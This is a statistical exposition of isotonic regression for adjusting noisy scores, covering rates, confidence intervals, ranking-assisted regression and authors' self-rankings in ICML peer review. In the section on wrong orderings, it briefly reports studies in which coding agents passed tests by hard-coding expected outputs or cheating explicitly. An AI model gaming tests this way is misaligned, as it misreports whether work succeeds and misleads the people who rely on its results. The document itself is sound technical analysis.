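No method that uses only the order can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors. Han and colleagues explain the rates by comparing the longest chain with the largest set of items in which the order doesn't compare any two. In a 10 × 10 × 10 grid, the longest chain has only 28 of the 1,000 items, while the largest uncompared set has 75. Suppose every item below those 75 has a true value of 0 and every item above them has a true value of 1. The order then restricts the 75 only to values between 0 and 1, and their scores can't be used to correct each other. In a grid with d ratings, the largest uncompared set makes up roughly n^(−1/d) of all items, which is the worst-case rate.

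Here too, the error falls less when the true scores change only in a few jumps. With two ratings, if the true scores are constant on each of k rectangular pieces, the error still shrinks almost like k/n. With d ≥ 3 ratings, the rate for isotonic regression is (k/n)^(2/d), again ignoring logarithms. Even if all the items are equally good, its error shrinks no faster than n^(−2/d) when d ≥ 3, whereas simple averaging would give 1/n.

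Less regular orders are harder to analyse. Applying the one-dimensional results to chains within such an order typically doesn't give a rate close to the best possible, as *Isotonic Regression in Multi-Dimensional Spaces and Graphs* (2018) points out.

A rubric with many criteria has the same problem. If ten yes-or-no marks are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, only 11% of pairs of answers are comparable. One remedy is to make the stronger assumption that quality is a sum of separate non-decreasing functions, one for each criterion. Han and colleagues note that this restores the n^(−2/3) rate, with a constant that depends on the number of criteria. The assumption rules out interactions, such as clarity mattering only when the answer is correct.

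### Confidence intervals

The error of an ordinary average is approximately normal, and its spread is easy to estimate. Neither is true of a score adjusted by isotonic regression, so it is harder to tell how far that score could be from the truth.

Put the items at equal distances from 0 to 1, let f(t) be the true value at position t, and let f′(t) be the slope there. Guntuboyina and Sen give the large-sample result: if the slope is positive,

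n^(1/3)(f̂(t) − f(t)) approaches (4σ²f′(t))^(1/3) × Z.

Here Z has Chernoff's distribution, which is the distribution of the point h where a random walk in continuous time (Brownian motion) plus h² is lowest. Its shape is known: *Nonparametric inference for sublevel-set probabilities of conditional average treatment effect functions* (2026) gives its 97.5% point as about 0.998. An approximate 95% interval is therefore

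f̂(t) ± 0.998 × (4σ²f′(t)/n)^(1/3).

With σ = 1, a slope of 1 and 1,000 items, the interval is ±0.16, and with a slope of 8 it is twice as wide. But the slope is unknown, and we can't get it from the fit, which is a staircase with a slope of zero on each step and no slope at the jumps. The formula also fails where the true values are flat, because the error there shrinks like n^(−1/2) and has a different distribution.

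The bootstrap, the usual way around such difficulties, fails for isotonic regression. It draws new datasets from the original one with replacement, repeats the fit on each and uses the spread of the results, but that spread is wrong even in very large samples. Resampling the residuals (the differences between the scores and the fit) and adding them back to the fit also fails, because the simulated data then come from a step function instead of a smooth curve.

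Smoothing the staircase before adding the residuals solves the problem, but the user must choose how much to smooth. In *Generative modeling for the bootstrap*, Tran, Ye and colleagues (2026) instead train a generative model on the data and draw the new datasets from it. They give conditions under which this works for isotonic regression with flow models, which turn random noise into data through a series of invertible steps. They have no comparable guarantee for generative adversarial networks, another common type of generative model.

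Banerjee and Wellner's method avoids estimating the slope. To test whether f(t) could be, say, 6, it fits the data twice, once freely and once with the items before t held at or below 6 and the items after t held at or above 6. It rejects 6 if the restricted fit is much worse, and the interval is the set of values it doesn't reject. The cut-off for "much worse" depends on the noise variance but not on the slope. All these results are for large samples, so they are poor guides to the uncertainty in a chain of six answers.

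### A few scores and a long ranking

In the examples so far every item has a score. In practice reliable scores may be expensive and rankings cheap. Xu, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Regression with Comparisons*, asked how well one can predict scores from a few noisy labels and a ranking of many more items. Their ranking-regression algorithm (R²) starts with n items, each described by d numerical features. All n have a place in the ranking, but only m of them, chosen at random, have a label. It has four steps:

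1. Sort all n items by the ranking.
2. Run isotonic regression on the m labelled items.
3. Give each unlabelled item the adjusted score of the closest labelled item at or below it in the ranking, or 0 if there is none.
4. To score a new item, find the ranked item with the most similar features and use its score.

Labels are still necessary, because a ranking doesn't show how far apart the items are.

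Xu and colleagues assume that the true values are bounded and change gradually with the features. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they show that the mean squared error is at most

m^(−2/3) + √ν + n^(−2/d).

The term m^(−2/3) is the error of isotonic regression on a chain of m labelled items. The ranking puts a share ν of pairs in the wrong order, and √ν is the error these mistakes add. The term n^(−2/d) comes from step 4, because a new item is never identical to its nearest neighbour.

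Without a ranking, the best possible rate is m^(−2/(d+2)). With eight features (d = 8), halving that error takes 32 times as many labels, while halving m^(−2/3) takes only 2.8 times as many. But halving n^(−2/d) takes 16 times as many ranked items, so the ranking has to be long to reduce the error much.

If the ranking is perfect, no method can have a worst-case error below a constant times m^(−2/3) + n^(−2/d), so R² is optimal up to logarithmic factors. How much error ranking mistakes add is much less certain. The lower bound replaces √ν with ν² or m^(−2/(d+2)), whichever is smaller. If 1% of pairs are in the wrong order, √ν is 0.1 and ν² is 0.0001, and the true worst-case added error could be anywhere between them.

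To guard against a bad ranking, Xu and colleagues fit the data with and without the ranking and keep the version that better predicts a held-out set of labels. Even if the ranking is bad, the error is then at most about what it would be using labels alone.

When the ranking has to come from pairwise comparisons, a sorting algorithm by Braverman and Mossel can produce it. If every comparison is more likely to be right than wrong by a fixed margin, the number of misordered pairs grows only in proportion to n, the number of items ranked, so the fraction of pairs misordered, ν, is about 1/n. With d features, √ν is then no larger than n^(−2/d) when d is at least four. A judge that consistently prefers the longer of two answers violates the fixed-margin assumption on every pair where the longer answer is worse.

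Separate rankings are less efficient than a single one. The bound for several rankings contains a term like m^(−2/3) for each ranking, where m is the number of labels in that ranking alone. Annotators who compare answers only within the same prompt produce a separate ranking for each prompt, so under this method every prompt needs its own labels.

If the true score is a weighted sum of the features, comparisons can replace even more of the labels. A second algorithm learns the relative sizes of the weights from comparisons and uses labels only to fix their overall scale. With m labels, n comparisons and d features, its error is about 1/m + e^(−n/d), ignoring constants, if the comparisons are accurate and well chosen. The 1/m term is unavoidable however many comparisons there are. Ordinary least squares has an error of about d/m, so it needs more labels for every extra feature.

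### Experiments with comparisons

In simulations with eight features and a perfect ranking of 1,000 items, the R² method needed about 50 noisy labels to predict nearly as well as a nearest-neighbour method with 1,000 perfect labels. The nearest-neighbour method predicts an item's score from the most similar labelled items.

Xu and colleagues then fixed the number of labels at 100 and ranked the items by their true values plus noise. The version of R² that averages five neighbours lost its advantage over the same method without a ranking when the standard deviation of this noise reached about 1. The ranking was very noisy by then, because the true values also had a standard deviation of 1. In another simulation, they built the ranking from comparisons. It had 11.8% of pairs in the wrong order but still improved predictions in almost every setting. For ν = 0.118, the √ν bound is 0.34 before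 any constants, about a third of the variance of the true values, which suggests that the bound is pessimistic.

The experiment on real photographs used 4,063 for training and 1,962 for testing. The labels were people's actual ages, and the ranking came from their apparent ages, each the average of about 38 guesses. R² beat the nearest-neighbour methods with fewer than 500 labels, and it still did better when every training photograph had a label. The ranking helped even though apparent age differs slightly from actual age. But the nearest-neighbour methods had no access to the guesses, so the experiment shows the value of that extra information as much as that of isotonic regression.

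The other test was about the nightly prices of Airbnb listings in Seattle, with 357 listings for training and 93 for testing. Five online workers estimated the price of each training listing, and two workers chose the more expensive listing in each of 1,841 pairs.

| | Direct comparisons | Comparisons derived from price estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about the real prices | 31.3% | 41.3% |
| Disagreement among workers | 16.4% | 29.5% |

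Comparisons were more accurate than price estimates but took about as long, averaging 64 seconds against 63. For the same total working time, the R² method predicted the real prices much better than nearest-neighbour methods did. The improvement was smaller when the target was the average price workers would estimate.

### Errors that no ordering removes

In the Airbnb data, real prices averaged $25 more than the workers' estimates. Comparisons between listings can't reveal this gap, just as comparisons can't reveal how much a harsh judge lowers scores.

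The effect of a shared offset is easy to add to the earlier calculation. On a chain, isotonic regression preserves the mean, so an offset of b adds b² to the average squared error both before and after the adjustment. For n equally good items, the average error that remains is

b² + σ²(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/n.

With ten items and an offset as large as one standard deviation of the noise, 65% of the total error remains, compared with 29% when there is no offset.

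Correlated errors have a similar effect. If the errors on any two items have correlation ρ, each error is the sum of a part that all the items share, with variance ρσ², and an independent part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Isotonic regression reduces only the independent part. For ten equally good items and a correlation of 0.5, the fraction of the error that remains is again 65%, and it stays above 50% however long the chain is.

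Neighbouring items can also share errors. Suppose the five lowest-ranked of ten equally good programs have one writing style, the other five have another, and the grader's error depends only on style. The ten scores then contain only two independent errors, so 75% of the error remains, as it would with two items. A long chain is therefore not evidence of a large improvement, although the total error still can't increase, because that guarantee doesn't require independence.

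Trusted scores for a few items can correct a shared offset. If those scores are accurate, the average difference between them and the grader's scores estimates the offset, and subtracting it from every score removes most of the error that can't be detected from the order. When the error differs between groups, each group needs its own trusted scores.

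## What a wrong ordering does to the scores

The guarantees so far hold only if the true values follow the imposed order. Suppose program D passed its three tests by hard-coding, meaning it looks up the expected output for each test input instead of solving the task. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 30 programming tasks ranging from JSON parsers to operating system kernels, documents coding agents that did this by memorising the visible tests in lookup tables. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built *EvilGenie*, an environment that makes such shortcuts easy, and observed explicit cheating by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

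A hard-coded program fails on almost any new input, so D now deserves 1 instead of 5. Nothing else changes, including the grader's scores.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 | |
| Grader's scores | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Isotonic regression | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 12 |

The grader's squared error is still 10, because a score of 3 is two points away from both 1 and 5. When D was honest, isotonic regression reduced this error to 4, but now isotonic regression raises it to 12. Lowering B from 5 to 4 still reduces the error, but raising D from 3 to 4 increases it by more.

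The basic guarantee fails because the last term in its expansion is now negative. With an honest D, the original error of 10 is the sum of the squared correction (2), the new error (4) and the last term (4). With a hard-coded D, the sum is 2 + 12 − 4, so the correction raises the error from 10 to 12.

### The values that the fit approaches

Better grading doesn't remove the error that a wrong ordering causes. If we averaged the scores of many graders with independent errors and no shared bias, the averages would approach the true values (1, 3, 4, 1, 7, 8). Those values violate the assumed ordering, so isotonic regression would still pool B, C and D at 2.67. The raw averages would have almost no error, but the adjusted scores would have a squared error of 4.67.

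Chatterjee and colleagues explain that when the assumed order is false, isotonic regression estimates the values closest to the truth that satisfy that order, which here are (1, 2.67, 2.67, 2.67, 7, 8). The error of 12 in the example is the squared distance between these values and the truth (4.67) plus the squared distance between these values and the adjusted scores (7.33), and more data reduces only the second distance.

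Even when the ordering is wrong, projection never moves two points further apart. The adjusted scores are therefore at least as close to the ordered values nearest the truth as the raw scores are to the truth itself (7.33 versus 10 in the example).

Chatterjee and colleagues show that if the imposed order is exactly backwards, the nearest values that fit that order are all equal. With enough data, every item then gets nearly the same score, however much the items differ in quality.

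### When a false order still reduces the error

A false order adds bias, but pooling still reduces noise, so the total error can go down. Bellec (2015), in *Sharp oracle inequalities for Least Squares estimators in shape restricted regression*, proved a bound that covers both effects. For a chain of n items with independent normal noise of variance σ², and for any true values θ*, ordered or not:

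expected ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ min over ordered u of [ ‖u − θ*‖² + σ²k(u) log(en/k(u)) ].

Here u is any list that respects the order, and k(u) is the number of constant pieces in it. The first term is the bias from using u in place of the truth, and the second is the error from estimating its pieces from noisy scores. A list with more pieces can follow the truth more closely, but estimating it adds more error. The expected error is at most the smallest sum of the two terms over all such lists.

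Statisticians call this an oracle inequality because it compares the fit with the estimator we could use if we were told in advance which items to average. It is "sharp" because the bias term has a coefficient of 1, where an earlier bound by Chatterjee and colleagues had 6. Guntuboyina and Sen extend the sharp version to noise that isn't normal, but their bound multiplies the second term by 4.

Bellec also gives a more precise noise term, which is σ² times the sum of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/b over all pieces, where b is the number of items in the piece. The nearest ordered values in the example have pieces of 1, 3, 1 and 1 programs, so the noise term is 4.83σ² and the bound is 4.67 + 4.83σ². The raw scores have an expected error of 6σ², so using the false chain is certain to reduce the expected error if the grader's noise has a standard deviation above 2 points.

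We can calculate the effect exactly for two items. Suppose the order ranks the second item at least as high as the first, but the first is truly better.

| True lead of the first item | Expected squared error left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.5σ | 79% |
| 1σ | 92% |
| 2σ | 156% |
| 3σ | 276% |

A false order starts to do harm at a lead of about 1.2σ. The harm depends on the size of the reversal as well as the number of wrongly ordered pairs, but the ν in the bound for noisy rankings measures only the number. Averaging four independent graders halves σ, so it also halves the lead at which harm begins.

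On a long chain, even a completely reversed ordering can reduce the expected squared error. Suppose the true values of 100 items fall steadily by a total of V along a chain that should rise. Bias contributes about 8.5V² to the error and noise contributes 5.2σ², compared with 100σ² for the raw scores, so the reversed ordering lowers the expected error whenever V is below about 3.3σ. Giving every item the average score would lower it further. Any differences that remain between the fitted scores rank the items in the wrong order, so the fit is useless for choosing the best item even when its squared error is lower.

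Oliva, Meyer and Opsomer (2017) use a simulation in *Checking Validity of Monotone Domain Mean Estimators* to show how the balance shifts as data accumulate. They estimated the averages of four groups in a population survey, imposing an order that put the fourth group highest. The fourth group's true average was about 0.2 below the third's, and individual values had a standard deviation of 3.

| Sample size | Error with the false order, relative to raw averages |
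|---|---|
| 200 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 |
| 2,000 | 1.35 |
| 8,000 | 2.71 |

The first three samples come from a population of 10,000 and the last from one of 40,000. The same wrong ordering reduced the error by 29% in the smallest sample but nearly tripled it in the largest.

### Ways an order can be wrong

Many orders are true on average but not for every item. Oliva and colleagues give the example of salaries, which may rise with pay grade on average even though some people earn more than people in a higher grade. Similarly, programs that pass three tests may be better on average than programs that pass two, but D isn't.

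Other orders hold only when everything else is equal. On the same task, passing four tests is better than passing two, but a program that passes two tests on a hard task may be better than one that passes four on an easy task. The correct order therefore compares programs only within a task. Economic theory makes many predictions of this kind, and *Testing Regression Monotonicity in Econometric Models* (2012) introduced statistical tests for monotonicity in one variable when several others also affect the outcome.

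An order can also hold over only part of the range. Suppose five answers of increasing length have true values of 2, 4, 6, 4 and 2. If we require scores to rise with length, the nearest ordered values are 2, 4, 4, 4 and 4. The longest answer, worth 2, then ties with the best one, worth 6. Unimodal regression, which allows a rise followed by a fall, would leave the true values unchanged.

Sometimes the order is reversed for a subgroup. For example, technical detail may make an explanation better for experts but worse for beginners. If most of the data come from experts, the average score rises with detail and the order looks correct. Imposing it on everyone then gives the highest scores to the answers that confuse beginners most. The overall error may still fall, so the harm would not show up in an evaluation that reports only that figure.

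Finally, the statements may contradict each other. If someone adds to the chain of six programs the false statement that A is at least as good as F, the chain becomes a cycle, and isotonic regression gives all six programs the same score, 5. Checking for cycles before fitting would catch this error.

### Detecting a wrong order

*Isotonic regression for metallic microstructure data* (2020) describes the classical likelihood-ratio test for ordered means, which checks whether ordered averages explain the data much better than a single common average. For the six programs, a common score of 5 leaves a squared residual of 34, while the isotonic fit leaves 2. This is strong evidence that scores tend to rise with tests passed, but it doesn't show that every step of the order is correct, because the residuals are the same whether or not D is hard-coded.

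In a companion test, the null hypothesis is that the order is correct. The test statistic is the squared size of the correction divided by the noise variance. In the version that Oliva and colleagues use as a comparison, the order is rejected if the statistic exceeds a cut-off from the chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of items minus the number of blocks. For the six programs, with a noise variance of 1, the statistic is 2 and there are 6 − 4 = 2 degrees of freedom. The 5% cut-off is 5.99, so the test doesn't reject the order.

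A correction of 2 is unremarkable, because a correct order can easily produce a larger one. If all six programs were equally good, their raw scores would have an expected squared error of 6, and isotonic regression would reduce it to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/6 = 2.45. The expected squared correction would be the difference, 3.55. No statistic based on these scores can distinguish whether D is worth 5 or 1, because the scores are identical in both cases.

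The test failed to detect the wrong order because the grader gave D the wrong score. If D had received the 1 it deserves, B, C and D would have pooled at 3.33 and the squared correction would have been 8.67, above the cut-off.

With many items, other tests can check for a fall anywhere along the chain. *Testing convex hypotheses on the mean of a Gaussian vector* compares the averages of neighbouring runs of observations, or the slopes of lines fitted to short intervals. *Decomposition with Monotone B-splines* (2024) splits a fitted curve into a rising part and a falling part, then tests whether the falling part is constant. *The geometry of hypothesis testing over convex cones* (Wei, 2017) studies how large a departure must be for tests of this kind to detect it.

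Small departures from the assumed ordering take a lot of data to detect. A simple 5% test needs 13 items in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that one group's average is lower than another's by one standard deviation of the noise. For a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, it needs about 310 in each group.

Oliva and colleagues developed a criterion that chooses between the raw and ordered averages by estimating how well each would predict a fresh sample. If the errors are independent and have equal variance, the criterion selects the raw scores when the squared correction exceeds 2σ²(n − k), where k is the number of blocks. For the six programs, the squared correction does not exceed the threshold of 4, so the criterion selects the ordered scores even though the order is false. In the simulation with four groups, it chose the raw averages 12% of the time with a sample of 200,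 60% with 2,000 and 96% with 8,000. It was least reliable in the small samples, where the false order still reduced the error.

A more direct check is to fit the scores with and without the order and compare both versions with trusted labels that neither fit used. New scores from the same grader aren't enough if its errors repeat. For programs, hidden tests are the obvious source of labels. *SpecBench* measures cheating by the gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests, and finds that the gap grows with task complexity. But Gabor and colleagues found that hidden tests improved detection only minimally on their shorter programming problems, while a language-model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases.

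Trusted labels are expensive, so it makes sense to check the items with the largest corrections first. In the original example, these are B and D, which both moved by one point. If the grader had given D a 1, D would have the largest correction, at 2.33 points. A large correction can come from a bad score or a false order, so someone still has to examine the program.

### Remedies and their costs

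The table compares four ways of treating the six programs, depending on whether D is honest.

| Method | Squared error if D is worth 5 | Squared error if D is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the grader's scores | 10 | 10 |
| Impose the full chain | 4 | 12 |
| Nearly-isotonic penalty, λ = 0.5 | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| Drop every relation that involves D | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The penalty limits the damage from a false order, but it also loses much of the benefit of a correct one. If the two cases are equally likely, the full chain has the lowest average error, at 8. Dropping D's relations is better once the probability of hard-coding exceeds 56%. The penalty's advantage is that the user doesn't have to know which program is suspect.

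The user has to choose λ. *Estimating Piecewise Monotone Signals* gives a theoretical choice that depends on the unknown true values. For practical use, it suggests minimising Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which estimates the expected error from the scores and the noise variance. For the six programs, with a noise variance of 1, this estimate is lowest for the full chain, again because nothing in the scores shows that D is hard-coded.

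*Computing monotone policies for Markov decision processes* (Mattila, Rojas and colleagues, 2017) uses the same penalty for a different purpose. A Markov decision process is a model of repeated choices in which each action has a cost and affects the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the best policy is often monotone. For example, the owner of a machine should keep running it while it works and replace it when it is broken.

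Their algorithm alternates between steps on the original problem and steps on a simplified version with a penalty for policies that break the order. The penalised steps get smaller over time, so the original problem determines the final answer. In a simulated problem with 10 states, 3 actions and 365 time steps, the benefit depended on a tuning parameter of the underlying solver. With the parameter at 50, the penalty cut the iterations needed to satisfy the constraints from 246 to 79. At 5, the best value for the ordinary solver, the penalty made little difference (68 iterations without it, 71 with it). At 1, it increased the iterations from 94 to 137.

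Mattila and colleagues tested only problems whose best policy is monotone. If the assumed order were false, their method would probably take longer but still find the right answer, because the penalty fades and the costs in the original problem are known exactly. Fading the penalty would not be a useful safeguard for a grader's noisy scores, because once the penalty reached zero, the result would be the raw scores with all their noise.

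Dropping doubtful relations avoids the bias they cause but leaves more noise. For six equally good programs, the expected squared error is 2.45σ² with the full chain, 3.28σ² without D's relations, and 6σ² with no order. Often only half of a program's relations are doubtful. For example, hard-coding can make D worse than its test count suggests but not better, so it is reasonable to keep requiring D to score no higher than E and F.

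The reason for dropping a relation has to come from outside the scores, for example from a hidden test or from reading the code. If we dropped every relation that the grader's scores contradict, the remaining relations would leave the raw scores unchanged.

If an order is true only on average, we can apply it to group averages instead of individual items. Suppose 100 programs fall into five groups of 20 by the number of tests passed. We apply isotonic regression to the five averages, then shift every program in a group by the same amount as its average. A hard-coded program keeps its low score relative to the others in its group. But almost all the noise remains, because noise in the averages makes up only 5% of the total. Even if all the groups are equally good, this method removes only 2.7% of the expected squared error.

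The last option is to abstain, either by leaving the scores as they are or by sending doubtful items to a human. Oliva and colleagues' criterion automates the choice to leave the scores unchanged. With a false order and a sample of 2,000, using the criterion limited the error to 1.13 times that of the raw averages, compared with 1.35 times when they always imposed the order. But with a correct order and a sample of 200, it raised this ratio from 0.72 to 0.80, because it sometimes rejected an order that would have helped.

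## Authors' rankings as a correction to peer review scores

A ranking can also be wrong because the person who supplies it has a stake in the result. Authors usually know the quality of their own papers better than reviewers do, but they want those papers accepted. Their knowledge would help because review scores at large machine learning conferences are very noisy. In a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, one of the largest, a second round of reviews would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

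Many authors submit several papers to the same conference. In *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (2021), the statistician Weijie Su proposed asking them to rank their papers before they see any reviews. The conference then applies isotonic regression to the review scores, with the author's ranking as the chain. Su calls this the Isotonic Mechanism. Suppose an author's four papers score 8, 7, 4 and 3, and the author agrees with that order except for ranking the third paper above the second. The method averages those two papers' scores, so the adjusted scores are 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. If the ranking is correct, the projection inequality guarantees that the total squared error does not rise.

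### Why authors might rank honestly

If a conference asked authors to score their own papers, they could simply inflate every score. A ranking gives them less room, because isotonic regression preserves the total, so one paper can gain points only if another loses them. Su (2022), in *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism*, proves that the true ranking gives an author the highest expected payoff under three assumptions:

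- The author knows the true order of the papers, though not necessarily their true scores.
- The noise is exchangeable, which means that shuffling the errors among the papers would not change their joint distribution. The errors may include a bias that all the papers share.
- The author's payoff is U(r₁) + … + U(rₙ), where r₁, …, rₙ are the adjusted scores and U is non-decreasing and convex. Convexity means that each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before.

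Su argues that convexity is plausible because an oral presentation attracts only slightly more attention than a poster, while a best paper award attracts far more.

Suppose the reviews are perfectly accurate, three papers score 8, 6 and 4, and U(r) = r². An honest ranking leaves the scores unchanged and gives a payoff of 64 + 36 + 16 = 116. If the author swaps the top two papers, the scores become 7, 7 and 4, and the payoff falls to 114. Reversing the whole ranking gives three scores of 6 and a payoff of 108. A false ranking causes more pooling, which makes the scores more equal and so lowers a convex payoff. If the payoff were concave, such as √r, it would be higher for the reversed ranking than for the honest one.

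The proof extends this to noisy reviews. We list the true scores in the order that the author reports and add noise to each. Because the noise is exchangeable, we can add the same noise to the honest list and to a false one without changing either expected payoff. The honest list has the largest true scores first, so its running totals are never lower than those of the false list, and the final totals are equal. Su shows that this remains true after isotonic regression, as in the example, where the running totals are 8, 14 and 18 with the honest ranking and 7, 14 and 18 after the swap. An inequality by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya then implies that the honest list has at least as high a total payoff for every convex U.

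The theorem compares complete rankings with each other and does not show that authors benefit from ranking their papers. Authors with convex payoffs do at least as well with the raw scores, because replacing several scores with their average never increases a convex payoff. They could avoid this averaging by declaring all their papers tied, if the conference leaves tied papers unordered. *Isotonic Mechanism for Exponential Family Estimation in Machine Learning Peer Review* (2023) proves that honesty is also optimal for coarser rankings, such as naming only the top third, when the conference fixes the group sizes. It suggests requiring a minimum number of groups so that authors can't claim that all their papers are indistinguishable.

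### Acceptance thresholds

The convexity assumption fails for authors who only want as many acceptances as possible. *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review* (Zhang, Schoenebeck and Su, 2023) gives an example with three papers of quality 2, −1 and −1, accurate reviews and an acceptance threshold of 0. With an honest ranking, the conference accepts only the first paper. If the author ranks the best paper last, the correction averages all three scores to 0 and the conference accepts them all.

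Real acceptance probabilities follow a similar curve. In *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2026) found that at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, the probability of acceptance in 2021 and 2022 rose steeply between average scores of about 4.5 and 6.5 and flattened above 7. An author with one paper at 8 and another at 6 could therefore expect more acceptances by moving a point from the first to the second.

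Awards fit the theorem better. Wen and colleagues found that the probability of a best paper award was a convex function of the score in data from ICLR and NeurIPS. They fitted logistic curves, which are convex wherever the probability is below 50%, so this result largely reflects how rare awards are. Their stronger result is that convexity is unnecessary if each author can nominate only one paper. The payoff then depends only on the highest adjusted score, which is the first running total in the proof, and an honest ranking maximises the expected payoff for any non-decreasing U.

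Zhang and colleagues propose a different use of the ranking for acceptance decisions. In the simplest version, the conference reviews an author's papers in the order given and stops at the first rejection. In their example, ranking the best paper last would prevent its acceptance, because the conference would reject the first paper it reviewed and never reach the best one. Honest ranking is optimal here even without convexity, as long as the author's reward for an accepted paper doesn't fall as its quality rises. In simulations based on ICLR data, a less strict version needed about 20% fewer reviews without lowering the total quality of accepted papers. The drawback is that the conference must either reject some papers without reviewing them or review them all and ignore some of the reviews.

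### The ICML 2023 experiment

*The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the mechanism at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 6,538 submissions in 2023. Right after the deadline, the researchers sent a survey to all 18,515 authors with a profile on the conference's reviewing site, and 30.4% completed it. Of these, 1,342 had several submissions and ranked them. Their rankings covered 2,592 papers. The survey told authors that their answers would not affect any decision.

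Nobody knows a paper's true score, so the researchers used the average of some of its reviews as a substitute. For each of the 2,530 ranked papers with at least two reviews, they picked one review score at random and averaged the rest. They adjusted the picked scores to fit the authors' rankings, then compared both the raw and the adjusted scores with the averages. The proxy error is the mean squared difference between the scores and these averages.

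The proxy error is larger than the true error because the remaining reviews are noisy too. Let ŷ be either the raw or the adjusted score, y′ the average of the remaining reviews, and θ the average score that a very large number of reviewers would give. If y′ is unbiased and its error is independent of ŷ, then:

expected (ŷ − y′)² = expected (ŷ − θ)² + variance of y′.

The last term is the same for the raw and the adjusted score, so it cancels when we subtract one proxy error from the other. The difference in proxy error is therefore an unbiased estimate of the difference in true error, even though we don't know either true error. True error is measured relative to θ, which includes any bias that reviewers share, such as a preference for fashionable topics.

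Most papers have several authors, whose rankings may conflict. The researchers tried three ways of combining them:

- Simple averaging runs the mechanism separately for each author who gave a ranking and averages the adjusted scores of each paper.
- The greedy method starts with the author who ranked the most papers, adjusts those papers, removes them and repeats the process with the rest.
- The multi-owner method divides the papers into blocks in which every paper has the same set of authors, then averages the authors' adjusted scores within each block.

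| Method | Proxy squared error | Reduction | 95% interval for the fall in true squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 2.57 | | |
| Simple averaging | 1.97 | 23% | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Greedy | 2.02 | 21% | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| Multi-owner | 2.07 | 19% | 0.42 to 0.58 |

Simple averaging reduces the error most but does not generally guarantee that honesty is the best strategy. The other two methods guarantee this under certain conditions.

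The percentage reduction in true error is larger than the table shows, because the proxy error includes the noise in y′. If every paper had three reviews with independent and equally variable errors, the single review's error would account for about 1.71 of the 2.57, and a fall of 0.60 would be a 35% reduction. Averaging in a second independent review would reduce the error by 50%. In practice, conferences average three or four reviews, which leaves less noise for a ranking to remove.

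Random rankings would also have produced some of the reduction, because pooling reduces noise even when the order is wrong. For two papers whose true scores differ by one standard deviation of the noise, choosing the order by a coin toss would remove about an eighth of the error. The adjustment helped, but the 23% reduction is therefore not a measure of how much the authors knew.

Other results show that the rankings contained information, but little about review scores. Authors' top-ranked papers averaged 4.80 on the ten-point scale, compared with 4.50 for their bottom-ranked ones. For 42% of authors, the bottom-ranked paper scored at least as high as the top-ranked one. The rankings predicted citations better. Su and Su report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that top-ranked papers received on average twice as many citations over 16 months as bottom-ranked ones.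 Some of that difference could arise because authors promote their favourite papers more.

### Objections and replies

The study was published with comments from six groups of researchers, and the authors answered them in Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Rejoinder*.

Several commentators objected that the mechanism helps prolific authors most, because a longer ranking removes more noise. Sanmi Koyejo and Andreas Haupt saw this as unfair to junior researchers and smaller institutions. In reply, Su and colleagues tested a variant that splits each author's papers into blocks by topic and applies the mechanism within each block.

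| Proxy squared error | Authors with 2 papers | Authors with 17 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 2.55 | 2.16 |
| Original mechanism | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| Topic blocks | 2.10 | 1.35 |

Only two authors ranked 17 papers, so the last column is a rough guide. The variant narrows the gap and still reduces the overall error by about 21%. Su and colleagues point out that averaging across co-authors reduces the influence of any one long ranking. Only 24% of authors had more than one submission, but 77% of papers had at least one such author.

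The upward bias that isotonic regression gives the top score also depends on the length of the list. It grows from 0.28 standard deviations of the noise for two equally good papers to 0.39 for three. If a conference compared adjusted scores directly, a prolific author's top-ranked paper would have an advantage over an equally good paper by someone who submitted only one, and the prolific author's lowest-ranked paper would have a matching disadvantage.

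Another objection was that authors would rank differently if the rankings mattered. In the 2023 survey, only 59% said they would probably give the same ranking. Koyejo and Haupt, along with Yoshua Bengio and Dinghuai Zhang, raised the problem of acceptance thresholds. Weichen Wang and Chengchun Shi added that conferences recur every year, so authors could learn to exploit the mechanism by trial and error. Ying Wang and Mengye Ren worried that authors might submit low-effort, AI-written papers to change the ranking.

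Professors might also favour their students' papers, especially when a student is about to look for a job. Su's theorem allows some favouritism, because a professor can value an extra point differently on different papers, provided they value it at least as much on better papers. A professor who cares most about a student's weaker paper violates this condition. The resulting error would be a bias, so collecting more rankings from professors would not remove it.

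Su and colleagues accept these concerns. They write that, even though the theorem is correct, the mechanism may fail in practice if authors have goals other than those the theorem assumes or don't understand why honesty helps them. They reply mainly that the danger depends on how a conference uses the rankings. They recommend first using the rankings to direct reviewers' attention instead of to decide which papers to accept.

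### The ICML 2026 policy

ICML adopted authors' rankings for this use in 2026, when it received 26,600 submissions. According to Su and Su, authors may rank their papers after the submission deadline, and the conference computes adjusted scores by simple averaging once the first reviews are in. It then sorts the papers into a few categories by the absolute difference between their adjusted and raw scores. The area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of each paper, see the category but not whether the rankings raised or lowered the score. They can reread the reviews or recruit another reviewer. If authors declare all their papers equally good, the scores don't change.

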